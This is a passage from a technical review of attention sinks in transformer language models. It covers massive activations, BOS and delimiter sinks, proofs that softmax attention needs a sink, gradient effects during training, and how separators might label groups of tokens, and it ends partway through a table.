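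Measurements of trained models show that a key's direction matters more than its length. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that the keys of BOS tokens are shorter than those of ordinary tokens, so their high logits must come from their alignment with the queries. A key half as long as the others still gets four times their logit if its cosine with the query is 0.8 and theirs is 0.1. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports the same combination of short, well-aligned keys in multimodal models. Setting just the largest dimension of the sink's key to zero greatly reduced the attention the sink received. Work cited in the survey by Su and colleagues also reports that sink keys are almost perpendicular to the average key, so the direction they share with the queries distinguishes the sink from the content.

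The best causal evidence comes from vision-language models, which turn an image into a series of tokens and place them among the text. A few image tokens often become sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that the keys of these image sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text's sink, with median cosines of 0.95 to 1.00 in most models, while other image tokens have cosines near 0. Projecting that direction out of the image sinks' keys reduced their share of attention within the image to zero, whereas projecting out a random direction changed nothing. Eight random image tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image when given the text sink's key, and at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

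These edits cover four models and 20 images, at the one layer in each model where sinks were strongest. Within that scope, they are strong evidence that the key makes a token a sink, since the tokens that became sinks had nothing else special about them. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) obtained a similar result by copying the sink's key to another token in four vision-language models, and also examined the queries. Most queries from the end of the prompt aligned positively with the sink's key. For those that aligned negatively, strengthening the sink direction in a key reduced attention to it, as the logit formula implies. A sink key therefore attracts most queries, but not every possible one.

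All heads in a layer receive the same residual vector from the sink, so each head's weight matrices determine whether it attends to the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* compares two representative heads in a two-dimensional map. In the head that attends to the sink, queries lie closer to the sink's key than to the content keys. In the other head, they are about equally far from both. Such maps distort distances, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement.

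Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of dimensions in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the match also depends on the distance between the two tokens. In a head with 128 dimensions and the common base setting of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00012. Over 4,096 tokens the slowest pair turns by 0.47 radians, which preserves 89% of a perfect match. A head can therefore still match a sink strongly at long range if the shared direction lies in slow pairs. Earlier work cited by Wong and colleagues suggests that slower rotation also lets sinks form away from the first token. Their results for the Qwen models fit this, but CodeLlama also rotates slowly and showed no such later sinks.

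### Sinks without massive activations

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test of setting massive activations to zero or to their average in many more models. These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia text, with a BOS token at the start:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
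| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The last column supports the 2024 finding that the values are constants, but the third shows that some models hardly depend on them. Owen and colleagues found no clear property that separates these models from the ones that do. They also found massive activations at meaningful words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models. This counts against Sun and colleagues' theory that models put these constants at tokens where little meaning would be lost.

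A model can also learn sinks without very large activations. When Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a bounded function in place of RMSNorm, its largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the same replacement cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153, but the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 61.0%. Adding a normalisation step after each block instead limited the largest activation to 520 and left the share almost unchanged at 44.7%.

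Massive activations can cause sinks in a particular model without being necessary for sinks in general, so these results are compatible with an experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that seems to contradict them. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the BOS token. The massive activation did not form, and the share of heads with a sink on the BOS token dropped from at least 85% in the middle layers to zero. But the model's key and query matrices had already been trained to use the massive activation, and the model had no other way to produce sinks without it. A model that never has a massive activation during training can learn to build a constant key in some other way.

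If massive activations exist to provide a constant key and value, a model that already has both as learned parameters shouldn't develop them. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in a small GPT-2 model, where adding the key and value eliminated the massive activations. Owen and colleagues reproduced the result for GPT-2 but not for their larger Llama model, whose largest activation was 1,512 with the added parameters and 1,416 without. In the Llama model, attention went to the added key in layers 3 to 6, then returned to the BOS token. So either massive activations in that model do more than provide a constant key and value, or the model learns to use them more easily than the parameters meant to replace them.

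### What holds for delimiters

Most of the detailed evidence concerns the first token. Shi and colleagues, Mudarisov and colleagues, and *SinkRouter* analysed only that token, and the experiment on LLaMA3 8B altered only the BOS token. Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of the first token and the full stop to zero together, so we can't tell from the collapse of LLaMA2-7B what the full stop contributes.

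Sun and colleagues show that in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop has the same form after normalisation as the first token, with two large entries and little else, and that the two tokens together attract most of the attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* offers an explanation. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the learned scales of the early normalisation steps, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large. In several early heads, such a token then attends mainly to itself, so it takes in little from its context, much like a first token. The same linear maps that act on the first token then turn it toward the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies.

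This explains why delimiters are good candidates for attention sinks, but not why only the first one becomes one in LLaMA2-7B. Every full stop has the same embedding, so on this account they should all become sinks. Something in the context must prevent the later ones from doing so.

Another experiment suggests that a full stop can take over part of the first token's role. Owen and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter Llama model with a BOS token at the start of every document. When they ran the model, attention concentrated on the BOS token if it was present, but split between the first word and the full stop if they left it out.

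To see how the later sinks in DeepSeek-14B form, Wong and colleagues also followed 75 tokens with little meaning that became sinks at layer 22. Their vectors had little in common with the BOS token's before that layer's feed-forward part and were almost parallel to it afterwards. By layer 19, their vectors already formed a cluster separate from those of similar tokens that never became sinks, so earlier layers had largely determined which tokens would become sinks at layer 22. Tokens to which layer 22 added a longer vector received more attention and remained sinks for more layers.

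Normalisation offers a simple explanation for the effect of length, although Wong and colleagues don't derive it. Suppose a token's existing content has length r, and layer 22 adds a perpendicular vector of length m in the sink direction. After normalisation, the cosine with the sink direction is m/√(m² + r²). Assume that a perfectly aligned key would get a logit of 9.1 while 1,000 other tokens have logits of 0, and that the existing content adds nothing to the logit. With m = r, the cosine is 0.71 and the token gets 38% of the attention. With m = 3r it gets 85%, and with m = 10r it gets almost the 90% that a perfectly aligned key would get. A token can therefore be a partial sink, and beyond a certain size a larger activation hardly increases the attention it gets.

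Other separators attract attention without massive activations. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) report in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* that boundary tokens received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens, yet had ordinary values in the dimensions where massive activations occur (0.71 against 0.73). This is a mild preference, far from a 90% share of attention. Research cited by Su and colleagues found much stronger concentration in code-writing models, where the two largest attention weights often total more than 80% and fall on structural tokens such as line breaks. High attention alone doesn't establish that these line breaks have a constant key.

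This difference matters for retrieval because it affects whether a separator can store information about the text. A separator with massive activations has a nearly constant value vector in the middle layers, so it can hardly store such information there. Without massive activations, the separator's text-dependent content stays at full strength after normalisation, so it could store that information.

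### One long vector dominates the rest

A massive activation also changes the geometry of the whole text. Stack the residual vectors of all tokens in a layer as the rows of a matrix X. Its squared singular values divide the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions, and if the largest one dominates, most of that length lies along a single line. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long row forces this to happen. Let M be the squared length of the BOS token's vector x₀, and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Then the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

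σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with x₀.

The square of the largest singular value of X is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, so any unit vector gives a lower bound. When v points along x₀, ‖Xv‖² is the sum of the squared components of the rows along x₀. The BOS token contributes M to this sum and the other tokens contribute αR, so the lower bound is M + αR.

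Dividing by the total, M + R, gives the share of squared length along the dominant direction. If there are 1,000 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the share is at least 91%, even with α = 0. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used an entropy to measure how evenly the length is spread over directions in LLaMA3 8B. It fell to 0.02 in the middle layers, but stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 when they prevented the massive activation.

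The theorem covers one long vector, but the same argument applies to a full stop with massive activations. If the full stop's vector is parallel to the first token's, as in LLaMA2-7B, its full squared length counts toward the bound, and there is still only one dominant direction. Long vectors in different directions would produce several dominant directions.

Content tokens don't necessarily lose information in what Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression. They found αR to be small compared with M, so nearly all of the dominance comes from the BOS token's own row, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the other rows differ. Normalisation also gives every row the same length before the next attention layer. After normalisation, the guaranteed share along the dominant direction is only 0.1% for 1,000 tokens with α = 0.

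## Why does training produce a token that most heads fall back on?

Language models trained to predict the next token repeatedly develop constant sink keys and queries that align with them, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly reward attention sinks. This happens partly because softmax attention can't do certain ordinary jobs without a sink. Training also strengthens a weak sink once it exists, and the causal mask and the training data influence which token becomes the sink.

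### A job that softmax attention can't do without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives a model a simple task. Each text starts with a BOS token, every later token carries several random numbers, and one of these tokens is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

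Some heads in real models have a similar function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

For a single layer of softmax attention, Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error on the task approaches zero, the attention weight each non-trigger token gives the BOS token approaches one on almost all inputs. To see why, let V be the combined value and output matrix, so that a token x with attention weight a contributes aVx to the output. The BOS token can attend only to itself, so its output is V times its own vector. The task requires this output to be zero, so when the error is small, V must map the BOS token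 to almost zero.

In the text BOS, x, where x is an ordinary token, the output at x must also be zero. The BOS token adds almost nothing to that output, so aVx must be almost zero, which means that either x gets almost no attention or V maps it to almost zero. A similar argument applies to attention from one ordinary token to another. Longer texts don't change this, because adding tokens can only lower the softmax weights of those already there.

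Suppose that ordinary tokens send a sizeable share of their attention to tokens other than the BOS token. V must then map many of those other tokens to almost zero. Among them are two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one coordinate. In the texts BOS, z, t and BOS, z′, t, where t is the trigger, the correct outputs at t differ by (z − z′)/2. But because V maps both z and z′ to almost zero, the actual outputs can differ only along the direction Vt. We can choose z and z′ so that they differ in another direction, and the layer then gets at least one of the two texts wrong.

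The output at the trigger depends on the ordinary tokens keeping their values intact. Softmax forces all positions other than the trigger to put their attention somewhere, and only a token whose value the task never uses can absorb that attention.

The result for multi-layer models is weaker. If the trigger comes third or later, on almost all inputs at least one layer has a non-trigger position that sends nearly all its attention to the BOS token. The theorem doesn't determine which layer, and it covers stacks with one head per layer, no feed-forward blocks and no residual stream. Ran-Milo also trained a model with four layers, four heads per layer and residual connections. One head in its last layer didn't attend to the BOS token, while other heads had clear sinks.

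A control with a different attention function shows that normalisation is responsible. ReLU attention sets negative logits to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a token's weights can all be zero. This control also divides the weights by the number of tokens so far, so that the layer can compute a mean. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task exactly with no attention to the BOS token. In single-layer models trained on 16-token texts, softmax attention at non-trigger positions put nearly all its weight on the BOS token, while ReLU attention put almost none there, at similar accuracy. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports no sinks in language models of up to one billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation.

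The BOS token appears in the theorem only because it is the one token that the task leaves out of the mean. If the task also left out full stops, the proof would show only that the BOS token and the full stops together take nearly all the attention. Tokens before the first full stop would still depend on the BOS token alone. Ran-Milo leaves other stable tokens to future work, but the reasoning suggests that a separator can serve as the fallback wherever a head doesn't need the separator's value.

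The theorem also sets a stricter standard than language modelling does, because its loss is the worst error on any input, so even rare noise counts. A real model can still predict well with some noise from an idle head, especially if later layers don't use the directions the noise falls in. A head that gives the sink 70% of its attention still cuts the noise by 70%. We should expect sinks to vary in strength with how much the noise harms predictions.

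### Noise spreads from layer to layer

In a deep model, small unwanted contributions accumulate. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent "over-mixing", in which repeated attention makes the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. They ask how much the final vector of token j changes when the initial vector of token i changes slightly, and derive an upper bound:

‖∂vⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂vᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ (product of the weights along each path from i to j)

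L is the number of layers, and C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. A path visits one token per layer, and the weight of each step is the attention between the two tokens, summed over heads. A path can stay at the same token because the residual stream carries that token's vector forward. Attention to a sink reduces the weight of paths between content tokens.

Without a sink, each layer mixes other tokens into a token's vector, and the dilution compounds quickly. Suppose each layer has one head that adds the values it attends to, unchanged, to the residual stream. A share p of each token's attention goes to a sink whose value is zero, and the rest goes to other tokens. After L layers, the token's original vector makes up roughly 1/(2 − p)ᴸ of the final mixture. With 32 layers and no sink (p = 0), that fraction is about one part in four billion. It rises to 5% with p = 0.9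 and 73% with p = 0.99.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. This fits the theory but is hard to interpret, because removing the BOS token may disrupt a trained model in other ways, as dropping the first tokens from the cache did.

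Their other tests compare whole models. The bound suggests that models should develop stronger sinks if they have more layers or train on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had practically no sinks and those trained on longer pieces had many, although all reached similar losses. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average rose with size:

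| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Both results can be explained without over-mixing. The simpler account also predicts stronger sinks in longer texts, because a head that needs to output nothing must suppress more tokens. A larger model may also have more specialised heads, each of which is relevant less often. Gu and colleagues found that sinks became more common with size in only one of five model families, Pythia. However, they counted every head that gave the first token more than 30% of its attention, and 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B already met that threshold, which left almost no room for an increase.

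The two accounts are compatible. A deep model benefits from many idle heads because they reduce over-mixing, and Ran-Milo's theorem shows that idle heads with softmax attention need a sink. But the benefit depends on what information the sink passes on. If a separator stores information about its sentence, a change to that sentence also changes the separator's value and affects every token that attends to it. Attention to such a separator spreads information, whereas Barbero and colleagues describe attention to the BOS token as limiting that spread.

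### Gates as another way to add nothing

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, compared gates, which reduce a head's output without a sink, with the opposite approach of making a sink easier to form. Their "force-sink masking" reserves a few of the residual stream's dimensions for the first token and confines that token to them, so every layer can recognise it immediately. They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The sink rate is the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average, and accuracy is the mean over five benchmarks.

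| Model | Sink rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.1% | 52.3% |
| Gates | 0.5% | 54.6% |
| Force-sink masking | 71.3% | 54.6% |

These figures are for the lowest of three learning rates, and the gains were similar at the other two. Higher sink rates did not consistently go with better performance in these results, although Peng and colleagues report that they did and conclude that forming a sink early helps a model. The gated model did equally well with almost no sinks. Among the standard models, the one with the lowest sink rate (33.2%) had the highest accuracy (54.0%), although its learning rate also differed. The results fit better with the idea that models benefit from any easy, reliable way for heads to add nothing, and that a standard model has to use part of its training to develop one.

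### How a weak sink becomes a strong one

The need for a sink doesn't explain how training produces one. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) studies this with a task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence starts with a BOS token, followed by characters. Usually each character depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character copies the one before that trigger. For example, the next character after "at" is "a".

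In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward part learns the ordinary character probabilities and the head does the copying. When Guo and colleagues switched off the head, copying failed but the other predictions were as good as before. The head attends to the character it has to copy when it is at a trigger character. At most other characters it is dormant and attends to the BOS token, whose value vector is very short.

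Take an ordinary character for which the feed-forward part already predicts the right probabilities. Using the earlier split of a head's output, the model's prediction is

log p + aₛvₛ + (1 − aₛ)c

where p holds the correct probabilities, vₛ is the value of the BOS token, and c is the mixture of values from the other characters. The first term is already correct, so anything the head adds can only make the prediction worse, unless it adds the same number for every character, which the final softmax ignores.

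If vₛ is harmless, training can reduce the damage from c by raising the BOS token's logit. Once aₛ is large, anything harmful in vₛ affects the predictions at nearly full strength, so training removes it, which makes vₛ smaller and the BOS token safer to attend to. Guo and colleagues call this cycle mutual reinforcement.

They also derive how fast the sink grows in a simplified version of the model. Let α be the logit of the BOS token, with all n other logits at zero. When α is large, 1 − aₛ is about n·exp(−α). Near the optimum, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as exp(−2α), and so does its gradient. This gives

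dα/dt ∝ exp(−2α), and therefore α ≈ ½ ln t + constant

Ten times as much training adds only about 1.15 to the logit, so its growth slows but never stops. In the other half of the loop, if the attention is large and fixed, vₛ shrinks to a vector with the same number for every character. With random starting values and the task's 64 characters, vₛ ends up about √64 = 8 times shorter.

The same mathematics also allows a solution with no sink, because at any value of α, the BOS token's value could exactly cancel the contributions of the other characters. This works only because the simplified model assumes every context contains each character the same number of times. In real sequences the counts vary, so no single value vector could cancel the contributions in every context. Ran-Milo's proof relies on the same kind of variation, because its tokens have random contents.

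Experiments with the full one-layer transformer mostly match the theory. Both kinds of prediction were close to optimal after 1,000 training steps, but the BOS token's logit kept rising until about step 100,000 while its value vector kept shrinking. With ReLU attention, the model learned the task within 200 steps, the logit did not rise, and the value vector did not shrink.

### Active and dormant heads in language models

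If heads go dormant when they have nothing to contribute, a head should attend mainly to a sink on some kinds of text and not on others. Guo and colleagues found an example in Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting both from zero). It attends mainly to a sink on Wikipedia articles but spreads its attention on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero clearly increased the model's loss on code and hardly changed it on Wikipedia. Another head in the same layer is more dormant on code than on Wikipedia. A third switches between active and dormant with no obvious difference between the two sources.

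Guo and colleagues examined training checkpoints of OLMo-7B to see whether sinks and short value vectors develop together, using the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." OLMo has no BOS token, and in layer 24 both the first word and the full stop became sinks. Their combined share of attention rose quickly to over 90% and stayed there. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of the two tokens became much shorter than those of the other tokens. The gap between the first token's logit and the others also grew in this period, but Guo and colleagues consider the rate of growth inconclusive as a test of their formula.

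They also appended 128 different tokens to the text, one at a time, and measured each one's attention logits. The logits for the first token and the full stop varied much less than those for other words. The full stop's logit was thus about the same for nearly every query, as the theory predicts for a sink.

This is good evidence that a delimiter can develop just as a BOS token does, but it comes from one short text. Guo and colleagues repeated the measurements on 128 Wikipedia excerpts, treating the two tokens with the most attention in each head as the sinks. The first token again had a very short value vector, but the second sink's value vector settled at about the same length as other tokens'. The excerpts were only eight tokens long, so the second sink was probably often an ordinary word. We therefore can't conclude from this test whether the value vectors of full stops generally shrink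 as they gain attention.

Whether sinks form, and how strongly, also depends on how the model is trained. Gu and colleagues trained models with 60 million parameters (not counting word embeddings), and sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Lower learning rates delayed the sinks and made them weaker, even with more steps to compensate. Models trained on too little text memorised it and formed no sinks.

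Weight decay, which steadily pulls a model's weights toward zero, strongly affected the sink rate. The rate was 15.2% without weight decay, 18.2% at the default setting of 0.1, and 41.1% at 0.5. At 5.0, sinks disappeared and the model barely learned. The model with a sink rate of 15.2% predicted slightly better than the one with 41.1%, with validation losses of 3.72 and 3.80 respectively. Even if some heads need a sink, the number of heads that develop one depends partly on the training settings.

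### Gradients concentrate on the sink

During training, each token's error signals flow back through the same attention weights that carried information forward. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, start from an exact formula for the gradient of the loss L with respect to a token's value vector in one head:

∂L/∂vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

Here aₜₛ is the attention from token t to token s, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture of values that t receives. If the first token gets 90% of the attention from every later token in a 2,048-token text, the gradients it receives have a total weight of about 1,840, compared with one for the average token. Gradients that point in similar directions add up, but unrelated gradients partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of tokens.

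In four pretrained models and several trained from scratch, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the first token's value vector and some through its key. None came through its query, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is one whatever its query is.

Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations develop in response to the concentrated gradient at the sink. When a gradient passes back through RMSNorm, it shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the residual vector, so if the vector is 100 times as long, the gradient is at most about a hundredth as large. A long vector at the sink therefore reduces the gradient that reaches the earlier layers. Peng and colleagues use the same property to explain why the sink is so stable, since an update of a given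 size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

To test this, Chen and colleagues multiplied every value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where C is a learned constant. This greatly weakens the gradient flowing back through short value vectors, like those of sinks. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to the others' fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained, but the first token's residual vector became much shorter. A control that changed the gradients but not the forward computation had a similar effect. This is strong evidence that gradients at the sink drive massive activations, at least in these models. It also explains how sinks can exist without massive activations.

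Guo and colleagues also found attention sinks without a long residual vector, in three-layer models trained on the Bigram-Backcopy task. When the models were trained with Adam, the usual optimiser, the first token's residual vector grew steadily longer. With plain gradient descent, the sinks remained but the long vector did not appear. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, so even a very small gradient that keeps pointing the same way produces steady updates.

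Chen and colleagues' modified models were also better at finding one of several competing facts in a long text. At one billion parameters, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 73.9% on texts of 1,024 tokens, and from 48.3% to 62.0% on texts of 8,192. Results on harder tests with a single fact were mixed. The modification also shortens small value vectors in the forward pass, so the gains may be unrelated to gradients.

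All the measurements concern the first token, but the formula applies to any separator. A separator receives gradients only from later tokens that attend to it, and training adjusts its value to suit them on average. The best constant value has no effect if those tokens' errors have nothing in common, but if the same vector would help all of them, gradients tend to push the separator's value toward that vector, and the separator could then fill the label role.

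### Why the first token usually gets the role

Every token can attend to the first one, but the words before a full stop in the middle of a text can't use it as a sink. This difference affects where sinks form. Earlier work cited by Peng and colleagues found that in models that alternate between full-attention and sliding-window layers, only the full-attention layers have sinks on the first token, which soon drops out of the sliding window.

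The first token is also easy to detect. It attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later tokens receive a mixture. Mixing makes vectors shorter, because their differences partly cancel. If all value vectors have length one and an average cosine of r with each other, a mixture with weights pᵢ has an expected squared length of

r + (1 − r) · Σ pᵢ²

For the first token, the sum and the expected length are both one. For a token that attends equally to 16 others, with r = 0.25, the expected length is about 0.54. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for a token 64 positions later. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers then amplify this difference.

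Being first matters only because it keeps other tokens from mixing into the token's attention output. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when the experimenters stopped it from attending to earlier tokens. Increasing the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but lengthening its vector did not. This helps explain how a delimiter can become a sink, since full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in several early heads.

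Gu and colleagues found further support for this conclusion by giving models one token repeated 64 times. A weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so in models with rotary position embeddings, every position had the same representation as the first and developed massive activations. The sink rate for the first token fell from 92% to zero in LLaMA2-7B and from 97% to zero in Mistral-7B. It was still 62% in GPT2-XL, which adds a different position vector to each token. On random sequences of tokens, all four models they tested had sink rates of at least 70%.

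The training objective can also move the sink. Gu and colleagues trained models with a five-token prefix whose tokens could all attend to each other. The first token was no longer the only one that every other token could attend to, and sinks appeared on other prefix tokens too. They also report that changing the training data distribution can shift the sink away from the first position.

### What happens when the BOS token is missing

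If the first position is what matters, a special BOS token shouldn't be necessary. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, with and without a BOS token fixed at the start of every training sequence.

| Training | Text at inference | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token always first | With BOS token | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS token always first | Without BOS token | 0.05% | 7.56 |
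| No fixed BOS token | With a boundary token in front | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| No fixed BOS token | Text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |

The model trained without a fixed BOS token used whatever token came first as its sink and performed equally well. When the model trained with a fixed BOS token was run without it, its sinks vanished and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). This model had not needed to learn how to form a sink on an ordinary token during training.

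Larger models vary in how they respond to losing the BOS token. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%. The drop came entirely from the first two layers, after which the model had turned the first ordinary token into a sink. Its loss on 64-token texts rose slightly, from 2.66 to 2.79. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, yet the loss also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39.

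Peng and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to sliding-window training, which would have taught the model to manage without a first token in view, but they did not test this. Without the BOS token, attention may instead have moved to delimiters and words like "of", where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in Mistral-7B. The sink rate would not detect this shift because it covers only the first position.

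A BOS token makes attention sinks form sooner. In Peng and colleagues' training runs, the sink rate after 20 billion tokens was 36% with a BOS token and 10% without one. After 100 billion tokens, it was 77% with one and 80% without, and performance on most benchmarks was about the same. They attribute the delay without a BOS token to competing demands on the first position, which the model must also use to predict the second word. A BOS token is always the same, so the best prediction from it is also always the same, and training soon has little left to adjust there.

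### When a delimiter becomes the sink

Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model on Bigram-Backcopy without a BOS token. Trigger characters and delimiters became sinks, but the first character did not, likely because it was now an ordinary character that the head might have to copy. The head therefore used the first character's value vector more than those of the triggers. A delimiter in prose may become a sink for the same reason, if heads seldom need to retrieve its content.

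When Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of the test text they gave OLMo, the first token and the first delimiter both remained sinks. The first token is therefore a sink mainly because of its position, and the delimiter because of its identity.

On prose, Llama 3.1 8B has no sink other than its BOS token, but its delimiters still resemble a sink. In one head of the first layer, where no token has yet received information from any other, the delimiters' keys were the closest to the BOS token's key. Their value vectors were shorter than those of ordinary words but longer than the BOS token's. The embeddings alone therefore make delimiters partial sinks, and the later layers of this model don't develop them further.

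Guo and colleagues suggest that whether delimiters become sinks depends on how much code a model was trained on. Delimiters carry a lot of meaning in code, so a model trained on more of it is less able to do without the information in their value vectors. By their estimate, Llama 2, in which delimiters do become sinks, was trained on at most 0.16 trillion tokens of code, or 8% of its training data. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 2.6 trillion, or 17%. But these models differ in many other ways, and code-writing models also concentrate attention heavily on line breaks, which would be odd if code simply prevented delimiters from attracting attention. The two observations are compatible if line breaks in code draw attention because of the information they pass on, which would make them hubs but not sinks.

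## Can a separator label the tokens that attend to it?

When several tokens attend to a separator whose value vector isn't zero, they all receive a component in the same direction. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, argue that language models use this direction to mark groups of tokens, a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". A sink catches a group of tokens by drawing their attention and tags them with its value vector. The head then releases the tagged tokens into the residual stream, and later layers retrieve them by their tags.

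A model could then retrieve text by its place in the prompt as well as by its content. Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction, a colon and a passage. If the passage's tokens attend to the colon in an early layer, a later head can find the passage regardless of its topic.

### How a shared direction selects a group

Let u be the separator's value vector after the head's output matrix. A token i that gives the separator an attention weight aᵢ then carries

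xᵢ + aᵢu

where xᵢ is the rest of its residual vector. Ignoring normalisation, a later head with query q has this logit for the token:

zᵢ = q · (W_Kᵀxᵢ) / √d + aᵢβ, with β = q · (W_Kᵀu) / √d

The first term measures how well the token's content matches the query. The second adds to the score if the token attended to the separator. If two tokens match the query equally well but only one carries an amount a of the label, that one gets exp(aβ) times as much attention as the other. If β is negative, the head attends less to labeled tokens.

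Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens carry the label and all the content logits are equal. Adding a bonus of 5.1 to the logits of those 50 tokens is enough to give them 90% of the attention. If they carry equal amounts of the label, the bonus doesn't change the ratios between their attention weights, so the head can still choose among them by content.

Under a causal mask, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so a full stop can label the text after it but not the sentence it ends. Every token can attend to the first token, so the first token labels a group only in heads where some tokens attend to something else.

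The catching step has good support. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaced one token of a text with an end-of-sequence token at various positions. The inserted token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of evaluations of models without gates, and in 71% to 99% of those with gates. When it was not at the start, the first position was no longer the dominant sink. A boundary token in the middle of a text can therefore draw attention from later tokens, but this experiment doesn't test whether it labels them.

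### The averaging task

The first version of the paper, *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (2025), includes a small task that labels can solve. A sequence has T tokens. A separator stands at position t, and all the other tokens are numbers, some before it and some after. At the last position, the model must output the mean of the numbers after the separator:

(xₜ₊₁ + … + x_T) / (T − t)

The model has two causally masked attention layers with one head each, and its attention logits are dot products without the division by √d. A number x starts as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is a large positive constant. A number's starting vector doesn't encode its position, so the model has to compute which numbers come after the separator.

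In the first layer, a number xᵢ has a logit of xᵢxₖ + 1 for a number xₖ and a logit of s for the separator. When s is large, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to it, while the numbers before it can't attend to it.

The value matrix drops the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, so a number hands over (0, 1) and the separator (0, s). Adding the head's output to the original vectors gives:

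| Token | Vector after the first layer |
|---|---|
| Number before the separator | (x, 0) |
| Separator | close to (0, 0) |
| Number after the separator, with attention a on it | (x, a(s − 1)) |

The second coordinate is now a label. In the second layer, the last position's logit for each token is essentially a positive constant d times the product of their labels. Only the numbers after the separator have large labels, so they get nearly all the attention, and the head reads out their first coordinates.

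By the theorem, as s goes to infinity, the last position's attention approaches 1/(T − t) on each number after the separator and zero on everything else, so the output approaches the correct mean. The hard part of the proof is showing that the weights become equal. The labels differ slightly because a varies with position, and the second layer magnifies these differences by a factor of order s². But a approaches one exponentially fast, so the differences shrink faster than s² grows.

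The solution needs very simple weights:

| Weights | Matrix, row by row | Rank |
|---|---|---|
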